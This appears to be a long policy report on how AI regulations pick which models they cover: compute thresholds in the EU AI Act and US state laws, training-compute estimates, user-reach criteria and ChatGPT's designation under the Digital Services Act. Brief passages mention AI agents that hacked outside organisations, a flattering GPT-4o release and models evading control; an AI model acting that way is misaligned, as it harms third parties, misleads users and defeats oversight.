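Both states limit most of these duties to catastrophic risk, which they define in a way that excludes nearly all risks that depend on exposure. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Harm from a chatbot that gave a million people bad advice in separate conversations would not qualify, even if the compute threshold were lowered to zero.

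Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would set tiered requirements by developer size, and Obernolte said it targets "the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This broadly follows California's approach, which applies one test to the model and another to the company.

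Two stronger proposals had joined it by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Both bills, like a revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. All three focus on what advanced models can do, and none was law at the time.

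### Working out a model's training compute

For most language models, a single multiplication gives a good estimate. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, so two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. With *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the total is

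$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published both numbers. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* is the number of parameters in use, not the total.

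The other method estimates compute from hardware use. Meta reported about 31 million processor-hours for this model, on Nvidia H100 processors that can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. In practice, Meta got about 40% of that speed. Multiplying hours, seconds per hour, speed and 40% gives 4.4 × 10^25 operations. The two estimates differ by about 15%. That hardly matters when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it could determine whether a model close to a threshold exceeds it.

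Erben and colleagues want regulators to require both calculations. A developer could understate one, but to understate both it would have to falsify the parameters, data, hardware and training time consistently.

### The case for compute

Because training compute is such a crude proxy, Heim and Koessler want to use a compute threshold only as a first filter. They would then base the developer's obligations on the results of testing the model, and allow precautions that turn out to be unnecessary to be removed. They think most AI rules should not depend on training compute at all.

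Compute suits that limited job because it is known early and hard to manipulate. A developer that reduces compute to escape regulation usually ends up with a worse model, whereas it can lower its score on a particular test without losing much of value. And because computing is expensive, the threshold mostly spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, not counting staff or experiments, so this last advantage is already weaker in the EU than in the two states. It weakens further as prices fall, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that computation per dollar doubles about every two years.

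Cloud companies could confirm the size of a training run, but Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act authorizes anyone to demand their records. They also suggested protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about compute.

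### Capability that the count misses

Training methods keep improving, so a given level of capability takes less compute each year. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train could be matched two years later with 5 × 10^24, half the EU's threshold. The estimate is very uncertain, but even a much slower rate would eventually bring equally capable models below the threshold.

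Work done after the main training run can also raise capability with little additional compute. Heim and Koessler cite research in which such improvements were equivalent to up to 5 to 20 times more training compute, although they usually added only about 1% to the total compute used. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations would stay below the EU's threshold, but after such improvements it might perform some tasks as well as a model trained with 4 × 10^25 or more.

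Heim has changed his advice on which computation should count toward a threshold. In 2024 he and Koessler wanted regulators to count only the main training run, because the later work was small and hard to track. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to post-training. In 2025 Heim, Erben and colleagues recommended counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the finished model's parameters. California and New York count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well.

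No definition of training compute can fully account for reasoning at run time. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early example of a model that reasons at length before answering. Letting it reason for longer can improve its answers without changing its training compute.

Distillation raises a different difficulty because the new model benefits from computation used to train another one. Suppose a developer trains a large "teacher" model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then trains a "student" on the teacher's answers with 10^25. The student may be nearly as good at many tasks. New York's original law would have explicitly covered the student. The amended law counts the computation used to train the student and to make any modifications to "a preceding foundation model", but training a new model on an older one's output probably does not count as a modification. The AI Act's recitals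 do include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but that is normally far less than the computation used to train the teacher.

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made several of these points in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast, and that fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. Heim and Koessler replied that she had identified real difficulties but had paid too little attention to the thresholds' purpose. A threshold used as an initial filter does not need to measure risk accurately if closer examination follows.

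Later events supported her view of the technical trend. Reasoning models arrived within months, and by 2025 Erben and colleagues accepted that the link between the main training run and capability had weakened. They also recommended thresholds that move with the largest training runs, which is close to one of her proposals. Legislators took less notice, and after President Trump revoked the US executive order containing a 10^26 threshold in January 2025, California and New York wrote the same number into law.

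Her critique is less convincing if the aim is only to identify the most advanced models. Developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models, so the models with the newest capabilities have usually still been above the threshold. But a regulator cannot assume that the models below it are harmless.

### How many models cross the line

The number of models above the EU's threshold keeps growing. When the EU settled on 10^25 FLOP in 2023, only a few of the largest models exceeded it. The largest training runs had been growing fourfold a year. If that continued, they would be 32 times larger after two and a half years, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be fairly ordinary.

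*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months, which is compatible with the forecast but too vague to confirm it. If the upper forecast were right and the Commission's evaluation unit stayed at 36 people, there would be more than eight models per person. Some of those models would be obsolete by then, but the unit could not examine the rest in much depth.

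Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that regulators could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Another option they gave was to set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning estimated that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let smaller training runs reach the same capabilities. Whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. If regulators want early warning of new abilities, they should raise it as the frontier advances. If they want to cover every model that can do a specific dangerous thing, they should lower it and accept that the list of covered models will grow rapidly. Society may also adapt to an old danger, which would reduce the need to keep monitoring every model that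 poses it.

The EU has not yet chosen. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's law every year, considering how early and how easily a developer could tell whether the law applies, and whether outsiders could verify the answer.

### A fraud detector with 300 parameters

Neither direction would help with some of the most harmful systems so far, such as the Dutch tax agency's risk-profiling algorithm. A rough calculation with an invented example shows how far below any compute threshold such systems are.

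Suppose a welfare agency builds a simple statistical model that gives each claimant a fraud score. It has 300 parameters, one for each fact in the file, and the agency trains it on 100,000 old cases, going through them 100 times. The same formula as for Llama, with cases in place of tokens, gives

$$6 \times 300 \times (100{,}000 \times 100) = 1.8 \times 10^{10}$$

This is more than 500 trillion times smaller than the EU's threshold. A single AI processor could do the arithmetic in less than a thousandth of a second. Yet if the agency scores a million claimants and wrongly investigates 1% of them, it causes serious problems for 10,000 families.

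A supporter of compute thresholds can fairly answer that nobody intended them for cases like the fraud detector, which is not a general-purpose model. Heim and Koessler leave bias and discrimination mainly to rules about how people use AI. The AI Act has such rules, and its list of high-risk uses includes systems of any size that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. But the 2026 amendments delayed the rules for those uses until 2 December 2027. Uuk explains that, from the same date, certain organisations will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it.

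The type of use is a better trigger here than compute. It is also better than a count of users, since the agency is the only user. An exposure-based trigger could still work if it counted the people the system scores. That count could distinguish a pilot project in one town from a system that covers the whole country, which the type of use alone does not.

### Do user numbers come too late?

The usual objection to user thresholds is that the number of users is a worse guide than compute to what a model can do, and is unknown until after release. Heim and Koessler exclude user numbers as a first filter for this reason, but suggest combining them with compute later to catch the most widely used models.

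The objection is right for weapons risks. Suppose, for example, that one in a million users of a model would use it to carry out a catastrophic attack, and that one in 10,000 would be seriously harmed by following its medical advice.

| Users | Chance of at least one catastrophic attack | People seriously harmed by medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 million | 63% | 100 |
| 10 million | More than 99.99% | 1,000 |
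| 100 million | Practically 100% | 10,000 |

With ten million users, an attack is almost certain. If a duty to prevent the first attack applied only from 45 million users, as with the threshold in the Digital Services Act, the attack would probably have happened long before the duty took effect.

The medical harm is different, because 99% of it comes after the first million users. A duty that starts at a million users would come too late to prevent the first 100 injuries, and the people harmed would have a legitimate complaint. But it could still prevent most of the other 9,900.

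The poor correlation between user numbers and capability also matters less for harm from bad advice. A more capable model may give better medical advice, but people may also trust it with more serious questions. Heim and Koessler acknowledge both tendencies and say no data show which is stronger. If so, compute is a doubtful guide to this kind of harm, even though it is known earlier than user numbers.

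A new product's user numbers are unknown before its first release. But most releases, like the GPT-4o update, change products that people already use, so a law can rely on those products' existing user numbers.

The timing objection still partly applies to harms that follow adoption, in part because an average of past users lags behind a fast-growing product's current use. Suppose a law applies once a service has averaged 50 million users over the previous six months. If the number of users doubles every two months, the service will have about 119 million by the time the average reaches 50 million. A forecast or a shorter averaging period would reduce the gap, but either would also cover some products whose popularity is about to fade.

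Loss of skill is a harder case because measuring it requires results from before the AI was in use. A hospital would have to collect those results when it buys the tool, even if few other hospitals have bought it. Regulators could later use a threshold based on the number of users to decide which providers have to pay for a full study.

The reply to the objection therefore works for harms that build up gradually and that a company can still reduce once they appear, but not for harms that a few users can cause or for duties that need evidence from before adoption. The state laws on frontier models mostly address risks that arise with few users or none, so legislators had good reason to choose training compute as the trigger.

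### Does revenue measure exposure?

SB 53's $500 million revenue condition protects small companies from the cost of writing safety frameworks and risk assessments. The compute threshold does this less well as computing gets cheaper. SB 53 is fairly explicit about this purpose, since the yearly review is supposed to keep the definition of a large frontier developer aimed at "well-resourced" ones. The condition might still look like an exposure-based trigger, because companies with more customers usually have more revenue.

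A threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would be a poor measure of exposure. A company that sells only $20 monthly subscriptions reaches it with about 2.1 million subscribers, while one that earns $1 a year from each user through advertising needs 500 million users. A developer that gives its model away might have more users than either and earn no revenue from them.

The law also counts the revenue of affiliates, from any source. A car manufacturer that trained a frontier model for its own engineers would be a large frontier developer from the start, even though almost no one outside the company used it. If a company sells only access to its models, its revenue follows use to some extent, particularly if customers pay by the amount of text they process, but a price cut could double use without adding to revenue.

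The revenue condition, however, weakens the argument that user numbers come too late, because revenue also grows after release. California and New York deal with this by using the previous calendar year's revenue, which a company already knows when it starts to train its next model. They could use the previous year's user numbers in the same way. A start-up that succeeded suddenly would escape either test for a time, but a company that already served hundreds of millions of people would know before training that the duty applied.

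## User reach in the EU AI Act: drafted as a trigger, kept as a criterion

A November 2023 draft of the EU AI Act contained an exposure-based trigger. Under that draft, a general-purpose AI model with 10,000 business users in the EU would have faced the same duties as a model above the compute threshold. The final Act keeps the 10,000 figure only among the criteria that the European Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model. A company that passes 10,000 business users takes on no new duties and does not have to report it.

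### Two drafts in six weeks

EU governments and the European Parliament settle most EU laws in private negotiations called trilogues. In autumn 2023, Spain held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, where the governments meet, and negotiated for them. Its paper of 17 October, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023), set out ideas for a compromise on general-purpose AI.

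Spain proposed duties for three groups. Providers of any foundation model, then a common name for a general-purpose AI model, would have to document it. Providers of "very capable" foundation models, which regulators would identify mainly by training compute, would also need outside testing and a process for managing risks. The third group was providers of general-purpose AI systems "used at scale" (a system is a finished product built on a model, such as a chatbot). Because wide adoption might bring higher risks, they would also need regular outside testing and risk management, whether or not the underlying model was very capable.

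"At scale" would mean 10,000 registered business users, which the paper equated with developers, or 45 million registered end users. Both numbers were in square brackets, which usually mark provisional numbers in such papers. The 45 million in the Digital Services Act are monthly users, whereas registered users include people who opened an account and never came back.

A provider above a threshold could have asked for an exemption by showing that its product did not have the risks that come with wide adoption. A grammar checker with 60 million users might have qualified. Regulators could also have extended the duties to a product below the thresholds if it posed risks that the model's developer could not deal with. That might have covered a companion chatbot with 200,000 lonely users.

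The October paper contained a second measure of exposure, the number of high-risk AI applications built on a foundation model, which regulators could treat as a further sign that the model was "very capable". The planned law already required companies to register high-risk systems, and they would also have named the model each system used. Regulators could then have counted the applications from their own register, without asking the model's developer. The later provisions on general-purpose models do not include this measure.

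By 28 November Spain had put the compromise into legal wording in a second paper with the same title, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Reach now applied to models instead of finished products, and it was a separate ground for classification. A model would count as having systemic risk if it had high-impact capabilities, if it had "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", or if the new AI Office decided it was equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and one with at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU would be presumed to have a significant impact.

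Under either presumption, the provider would have had two weeks to notify the Commission and could have argued that its model was an exception, as is now the case for the compute threshold. The threshold of 45 million end users had been dropped, so an app with 100 million consumers and no business customers would not have met the presumption.

| | October 2023 paper | November 2023 draft | Final Act |
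|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | Systems, meaning finished products | Models | Models |
| Number of users | 10,000 business users or 45 million end users (both provisional) | 10,000 business users | 10,000 business users, plus end users with no number set |
| Effect of reaching it | Duties apply unless the provider gets an exemption | Provider must notify, and the duties apply unless it rebuts the presumption | The Commission presumes a high market impact, which is one criterion for designation |
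| Compute threshold | Not yet set | 10^26 | 10^25 |

### What the final Act kept

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Article 51 kept the presumption based on compute, with the threshold lowered to 10^25 operations, but user reach was no longer a separate ground. The Commission itself can still designate a model after considering the criteria in Annex XIII.

That annex has seven criteria. Five concern the model itself: its parameters, its data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its performance on tests, including how autonomously it can act. Point (f) is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Commission must presume if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Point (g) is the number of registered end users, with no threshold. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, so the Commission could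 in principle find that a model has a very large reach and still decline to designate it.

The duty to notify also changed. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission about a model's capabilities or compute, but not about how many users the model has, so the Commission has to find out by other means that a model has passed 10,000 business users.

The wording of point (f) is also ambiguous. The presumption applies when a provider has "made available" the model to 10,000 registered business users, which might not require any of them to use it. If so, a cloud company with 50,000 business customers in the EU could meet the condition on the day it added a new model to its catalogue. Unlike most user counts, this number would be known at release, but it would measure how many customers the company has rather than how many use the model.

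It is unclear why the negotiators demoted reach. Shortly before the last trilogue, Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy did not support the Spanish presidency's approach to foundation models. But a general wish for lighter rules does not fully explain the result, because the deal also made the compute threshold ten times stricter. In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, written before the final text was public, Kutterer reports that the negotiators discussed compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. She thinks haste and the year's arguments about existential risk probably influenced how the deal connects capabilities to risk.

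The separate ground based on reach may also have been removed partly because it did not fit the November draft's definition of a model with systemic risk as one with high-impact capabilities. Removing it made the text more consistent, though not completely.

### A definition that points at capabilities

The remaining inconsistency makes it uncertain whether the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and mentions reach only as one of the ways such a risk can have a significant impact on the EU market. Only the most advanced models have such capabilities, so under a literal reading, a risk that any ordinary model could pose is not a systemic risk, however many people use the model.

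Suppose a company trains a small model with 10^24 operations and puts it in a free homework helper that 30 million Europeans use. The model tends to steer girls away from engineering. If the Commission designated it as a model with systemic risk, the company could reply that far weaker models have the same fault, so the risk cannot be specific to the most advanced ones.

The Commission could cite several provisions in reply. Article 51 allows it to designate a model with "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most capable models, and Annex XIII requires it to consider reach. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, treats "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, which is almost exactly the wording of the abandoned ground. Recital 110 states that systemic risks increase with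 both capabilities and reach.

However, the recitals are weaker support than they appear to be. They help courts interpret EU law but cannot override its articles, and the same sentence of Recital 111 begins with the statement that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The phrase about an equivalent impact is also odd, because it now refers only to the ground based on capabilities, which sets no level of impact for comparison. In November it referred to two grounds, one of which was about impact.

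People who negotiated the Act have defended the broader reading. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) told the Commission that a model can pose systemic risk because of its capabilities or because of its size and reach. Brando Benifei led the negotiations for the Parliament and Carme Artigas for the Spanish presidency, so they knew what they had meant to agree. But they wrote more than a year after the deal, during a dispute about how to apply it.

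That dispute was about a code of practice, a document that providers can follow to show they comply with the Act. The draft code made it voluntary to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Benifei and colleagues objected that its drafters had confused the capabilities that can bring a model under the rules with the risks that its provider must then assess. In their view, once the Commission has designated a model on either basis, the provider must assess all the model's systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights.

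The definition could also defeat a designation in a second way, because the Act's duties are to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Even if a court accepted that the Commission could designate the homework helper for its reach, the company could argue that biased career advice was not a systemic risk, so it had nothing to assess. Kutterer raised this problem early on, asking whether the definition would exclude familiar risks of smaller models even once those risks had become systemic.

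The Commission's descriptions have varied. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe systemic risks as specific to "the most advanced" models, while a Commission web page about the guidelines refers to providers of the "most advanced or most impactful" models. Neither is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. On the text of the definition, the company with the homework helper has the better argument. The Commission would have a stronger case with a widely used model just below the compute threshold, where it could cite both reach and capabilities.

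The Commission appears not to have designated any model under Annex XIII by early December 2026, or to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, so the first enforcement test did not concern user reach. The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in designating the models behind such agents. It has used the number of users to designate ChatGPT, but under a different law, as its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced.

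The uncertainty also has little practical effect for now, because many of the most popular models were probably trained with more than 10^25 operations. Designation for reach would matter mainly for small models with many users. These could become more common as developers learn to get good results from less compute, and because companies have a reason to give free users the cheapest model that satisfies them.

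### Why bias might grow with reach

The Commission would still need a way to count users before it could apply points (f) and (g) consistently. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. They wrote the study as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the proposals are their own.

They began with the harms that a count of users should help to prevent. A chatbot influences what information people see and how it is framed. The effect on any one person may be slight and gradual, but when millions of people use the same model, the slight effects can add up to a change in public opinion. The authors give four examples:

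- A model with a political bias might argue against AI regulation whenever the subject came up, and sway some of its users.
- One with a gender bias might repeat stereotypes when it helps people write stories.
- A model that treats American customs as normal might make other cultures more alike, and serve people from those cultures less well.
- One that is unreliable about climate change might leave many people with the same misconception.

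None of these harms requires an advanced model. Any reasonably capable language model can be biased, and ordinary use is enough to spread the bias. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so they expect these harms to be less severe than those people fear from the most capable models. But they think these harms are almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic ones are.

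A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters to count each model's users separately. Suppose a model's bias changes the vote of one regular user in 500, always in favour of the same party. With 50,000 users, that is 100 votes. With 20 million, it is 40,000, which could decide a close national election. If the 20 million users were instead divided equally among ten models, each favouring one of two parties at random, each model would change 4,000 votes, but many of the changes would cancel out. The typical net change would be about 13,000 votes (4,000 × √10), roughly a third of the change when everyone uses the same model.

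The cancellation depends on the models having different biases. If all ten learned the same bias from similar data, the total would be 40,000 votes again, and counting any single model's users would not reveal that total.

The study argues from examples like these and does not measure how much biased chatbots change people's views, so its main premise remains plausible but unquantified. A small effect on each person could fade within days, or people could discount what a chatbot tells them about politics. The argument is stronger for poor service to minority groups, because each bad answer does harm whether or not it changes anyone's mind.

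The study also leaves out two important kinds of exposure. One is the effect of AI in general, such as job losses, because the Act regulates specific models. The other is a model's use in critical places such as hospitals, power grids and banks, where the type of user matters more than how many there are.

### What counts as a user

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model by giving it input and getting a response. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot or an office worker who uploads a document for analysis. People who read an AI-written article or whose email passes through an AI spam filter don't count.

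They exclude indirect exposure because otherwise almost every internet user would be within reach of every major model, and the number would not help tell models apart. But the count can then miss the people with most at stake. If a recruiter uses a model to sort 10,000 job applications, only the recruiter counts towards the model's reach. The families that the Dutch tax agency wrongly pursued would not have counted either.

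People reach a model in two main ways. They can type into a website or app, called a user interface, and read the answers there. Or they can use other software that sends requests to the model and receives its answers through an application programming interface (API). A company that wants a chatbot in its own product usually pays for API access, and its customers may never learn whose model they are using.

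The study considers several ways to measure reach. In the first three rows of the table, *N* is a minimum number of monthly requests, which excludes people who tried the model once.

| Candidate measure | Recommendation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Registered users of an interface who send more than *N* requests | Use | One account is usually one person |
| Internet addresses that send more than *N* requests | Use where people need not register | Noisier, since one person may have several addresses |
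| API users who send more than *N* requests | Use together with interface counts | One API user may be a company with a million customers |
| API keys, the passwords that software uses | Reject | One user can create many, and a key is not tied to one model |
| Total API requests | Reject | One user can send any number |
| Downloads, "likes", web searches, citations or news coverage | Reject | They show popularity, not how many people in the EU use the model this month |
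| Surveys of the public | Reject | Costly, and people rarely know which version of a model they use |

Counting internet addresses can also undercount users, since a whole office or household may share one. But the study's case is convincing for interfaces with registration, because the company that runs a chatbot generally knows how many accounts were active last month and roughly where they are, and outsiders have no comparable source.

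That strength is also a weakness, because the regulator would depend on companies' own figures. It can test a claim about training compute with two independent calculations. Röttger and colleagues offer no similar check for user numbers, and they consider survey data good enough only to estimate the users of a whole product or family of models. Even so, if a survey found twice as many users of a product as its provider reported, that would be a good reason for an audit.

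### Monthly reports and two thresholds

Under the proposal, whoever makes a model available to users would submit the reports, even if they did not develop it.

1. Each company checks how many people in the EU use any of its general-purpose models, through an interface or an API. Below a *reporting threshold*, it does nothing more.
2. A company above that threshold sends the regulator three numbers a month for each model: registered interface users, internet addresses of unregistered users, and API users.
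3. The regulator adds up the numbers for each model across all the companies that offer it.
4. It compares the total with a *trigger threshold*. Above this, reach would count as a factor in deciding whether the model poses systemic risk.

For one model in one month, the regulator's total is

$$\text{Reported reach} = \sum_{\text{companies}} (U + I + A)$$

where *U* is registered users, *I* is internet addresses and *A* is API users.

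The study does not set either threshold, because nobody outside the companies knows how users are distributed among models and providers. Röttger and colleagues expect a few companies to have most of the users and many others to have very few. They think a reporting threshold in the thousands of users would cover hundreds of companies. The regulator could later adjust it to cover, for example, 90% of all use or the 100 largest providers. Röttger and colleagues reject a threshold based on revenue or staff, because a small company can have many users. The trigger threshold would be in the millions of users and cover only the most popular models.

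The regulator could collect the data for setting these numbers by requiring reports for several months before any other duty began. Companies would then have to keep reporting until they could show that they had fallen below the threshold. The number of requests *N* also needs a value, which the paper proposes setting above one but low enough to include casual users.

Monthly totals would be more current than a half-yearly average, but they would still arrive too late for some problems. A report for April 2025 would have reached a regulator after OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering version of GPT-4o.

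### One model, counted and miscounted

The system's main difficulty is that one model can reach people by many routes. Suppose a developer offers a model through its own app and an API, and also publishes the weights (the model's trained parameters), so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The numbers below are invented counts of people in the EU who use the model regularly in one month.

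| Route to the model | People | Number reported |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Programmers who use the developer's API themselves | 1,999 | 1,999 |
| A language-learning company's API account | – | 1 |
| That company's product | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| A cloud company's chat site, running downloaded weights | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 300 small firms running the weights for 500 staff each | 150,000 | 0 |
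| People running the weights on their own computers | 50,000 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4,902,000** |

Of the 1.5 million people who use the language-learning product, 500,000 also use the developer's app, so the reports count them twice. The reports also count the company's API account as a user, though it is not a separate person, so they overstate the total by 500,001.

They also omit 200,000 people. Each small firm is below the reporting threshold, and the study deliberately ignores people who run a model for themselves. The true number is therefore

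$$4{,}902{,}000 - 500{,}001 + 200{,}000 = 4{,}601{,}999$$

The reported total is about 6.5% too high. If the trigger threshold were 4.75 million, the model would exceed it only because of this error. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect overall, and an error of this size is tolerable if crossing the threshold only leads to a closer look.

A missing report would cause a larger error. If the language-learning company did not report, the total would fall to 3,402,000, about 26% below the true number. The developer could not supply the missing figure, because it sees the company's account and requests but not the 1.5 million people who use its product. The October 2023 paper called counting "straight-forward" for systems provided through an API, but that is true only of counting business users, not the people those businesses serve.

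According to the same paper, a method for counting the users of downloaded weights still had to be developed. The study's solution is to ask whoever runs the model for other people how many users they have. Counting downloads would not work, because one download can serve many people. In the example, there might be 50,301 downloads: one by the cloud company, 300 by the small firms and 50,000 by individuals. The cloud company's download alone would account for 400,000 of the 600,000 people who use the weights.

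Ignoring private use is reasonable while running a model at home takes some skill. It would be less reasonable if a phone maker built the model into its devices. The proposal would require the phone maker to report, since it provides the interface, but the company may have no record of who uses a model that runs entirely on the phone. The count could miss millions of people unless the phones sent back usage data, which many owners would reasonably dislike.

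Annex XIII would produce a very different result for the same model. The developer has at most 2,000 registered business users through its API, and people who download the weights may not have to register at all. The presumption at 10,000 registered business users would not apply unless the cloud company's business customers made up the difference, even though 4.6 million people use the model. A specialised model sold to 10,000 accounting firms with five employees each would meet the presumption with 50,000 users. The number of business users roughly indicates how many products and firms might suffer if the model failed, whereas the study's number is better suited to measuring the gradual influence of a biased model on the public.

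### Weak points of the proposal

The study counts each version of a model separately because the Act applies to models, not to products such as ChatGPT. A company could therefore easily stay below a user threshold by dividing its users among several versions. If the threshold were 5 million users, a company whose chatbot had 12 million could assign a third of them to each of three slightly different versions, and each version would have only 4 million. The versions could still share the same bias, since they would be nearly the same model. A rule that added up the users of closely related versions would prevent this, but regulators would have to decide how much a model can change before it counts as a new one.

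It is also unclear who must report. Röttger and colleagues say that they do not address whether the Act permits such a requirement. The Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to the models' providers, and the language-learning company is more likely to count as the provider of a system built on one. If the Commission can demand numbers only from the model's developer, it will not get the company's report, which made the largest difference in the example.

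Designation would also bring some duties that do not suit the problem. In the draft code of practice that the study examined, several obligations dealt with dangerous capabilities, including a duty to protect a model's weights from theft. Protecting the weights does not make a chatbot less biased, and it is pointless for a model whose weights anyone can download. Other obligations would be more useful, such as the required report on a model's risks, which could include tests for bias. But the draft listed discrimination and harm to democratic processes only as further risks for providers to consider, so a model that came under the rules because of its reach might never have been tested for bias.

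The study lists three drawbacks of using reach at all. More providers would have to comply, which could divert attention from the most capable models. Rules about bias are politically contentious, and some governments think bias is outside a safety regulator's remit. The regulator would also need experts on social effects as well as on weapons and cyberattacks, which would place a serious demand on the Commission's small evaluation unit. As a partial answer, the October 2023 paper had suggested paying for additional staff with levies on very capable models and on systems used at scale.

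A fixed number of users also treats every popular model as equally worrying. Kutterer describes a more flexible approach from a study of disinformation that the Commission published in connection with the Digital Services Act. Its authors combined the danger of a piece of content with the size of its audience, so that more dangerous content needed a smaller audience to count as a systemic risk. Applied to models, the threshold would fall as the expected harm per user rose:

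$$\text{User threshold} = \frac{\text{Number of people harmed that justifies action}}{\text{Share of users harmed}}$$

If regulators wanted to act before a model seriously misled 1,000 people, the threshold would be 1 million users for a model that misled one user in 1,000, and 100 million for one that misled one in 100,000. Regulators would have to estimate each model's rate by testing it. They could not test every model on the market, so they would probably still need a plain count of users to decide which ones to test first.

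## ChatGPT under the EU Digital Services Act

The user threshold in the Digital Services Act (DSA) brings duties, unlike the AI Act's figure of 10,000 business users. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission applied it to ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest rules. By then, ChatGPT had several times the required 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission had taken ten months to decide that a chatbot could be a search engine, and lawyers still disagree about whether the rules cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web.

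### Who counts towards the 45 million

The DSA's recitals, in the final text from the Council of the EU, justify the threshold on the grounds that a service's risks may have a disproportionate impact once it reaches a significant share of the population. They set that share at 10% of the EU's population, or 45 million people, a number that also appeared in the October 2023 paper on the AI Act. They give no evidence that anything changes at 10%. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) also assumes that the services with the widest reach have the most potential for impact.

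The Commission must adjust the user threshold if the EU's population changes by at least 5%. By late 2025 the population had grown by 2.7 million, or about 0.6%, according to the European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025).

At least every six months, every online platform and search engine must publish its average number of monthly "active recipients" in the EU. If the average for the past six months is 45 million or more, the Commission designates the service as a "very large online platform" or a "very large online search engine". The extra duties apply four months after the Commission notifies the company (Article 33, reprinted in full in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The Commission must end the designation if the service stays below the threshold for a whole year.

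An active recipient of a search engine is anyone who submits a query and sees the results, with or without an account. Each person counts once per month, however many searches they make, and the monthly counts are averaged over six months. Someone who searches once a month therefore adds one to the average, the same as a daily user, while someone who searches only once in the six months adds a sixth.

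The threshold therefore doesn't measure how heavily people use a service. Suppose 50 million people each spend one minute a month with a search chatbot, and 5 million people each talk to a companion chatbot for two hours a day. The search chatbot would be above the threshold and the companion chatbot far below it, even though people would use the search chatbot for about 830,000 hours a month and the companion chatbot for 300 million. If long conversations are riskier, as OpenAI's tests of its earlier models suggested, the product above the threshold is the less worrying one.

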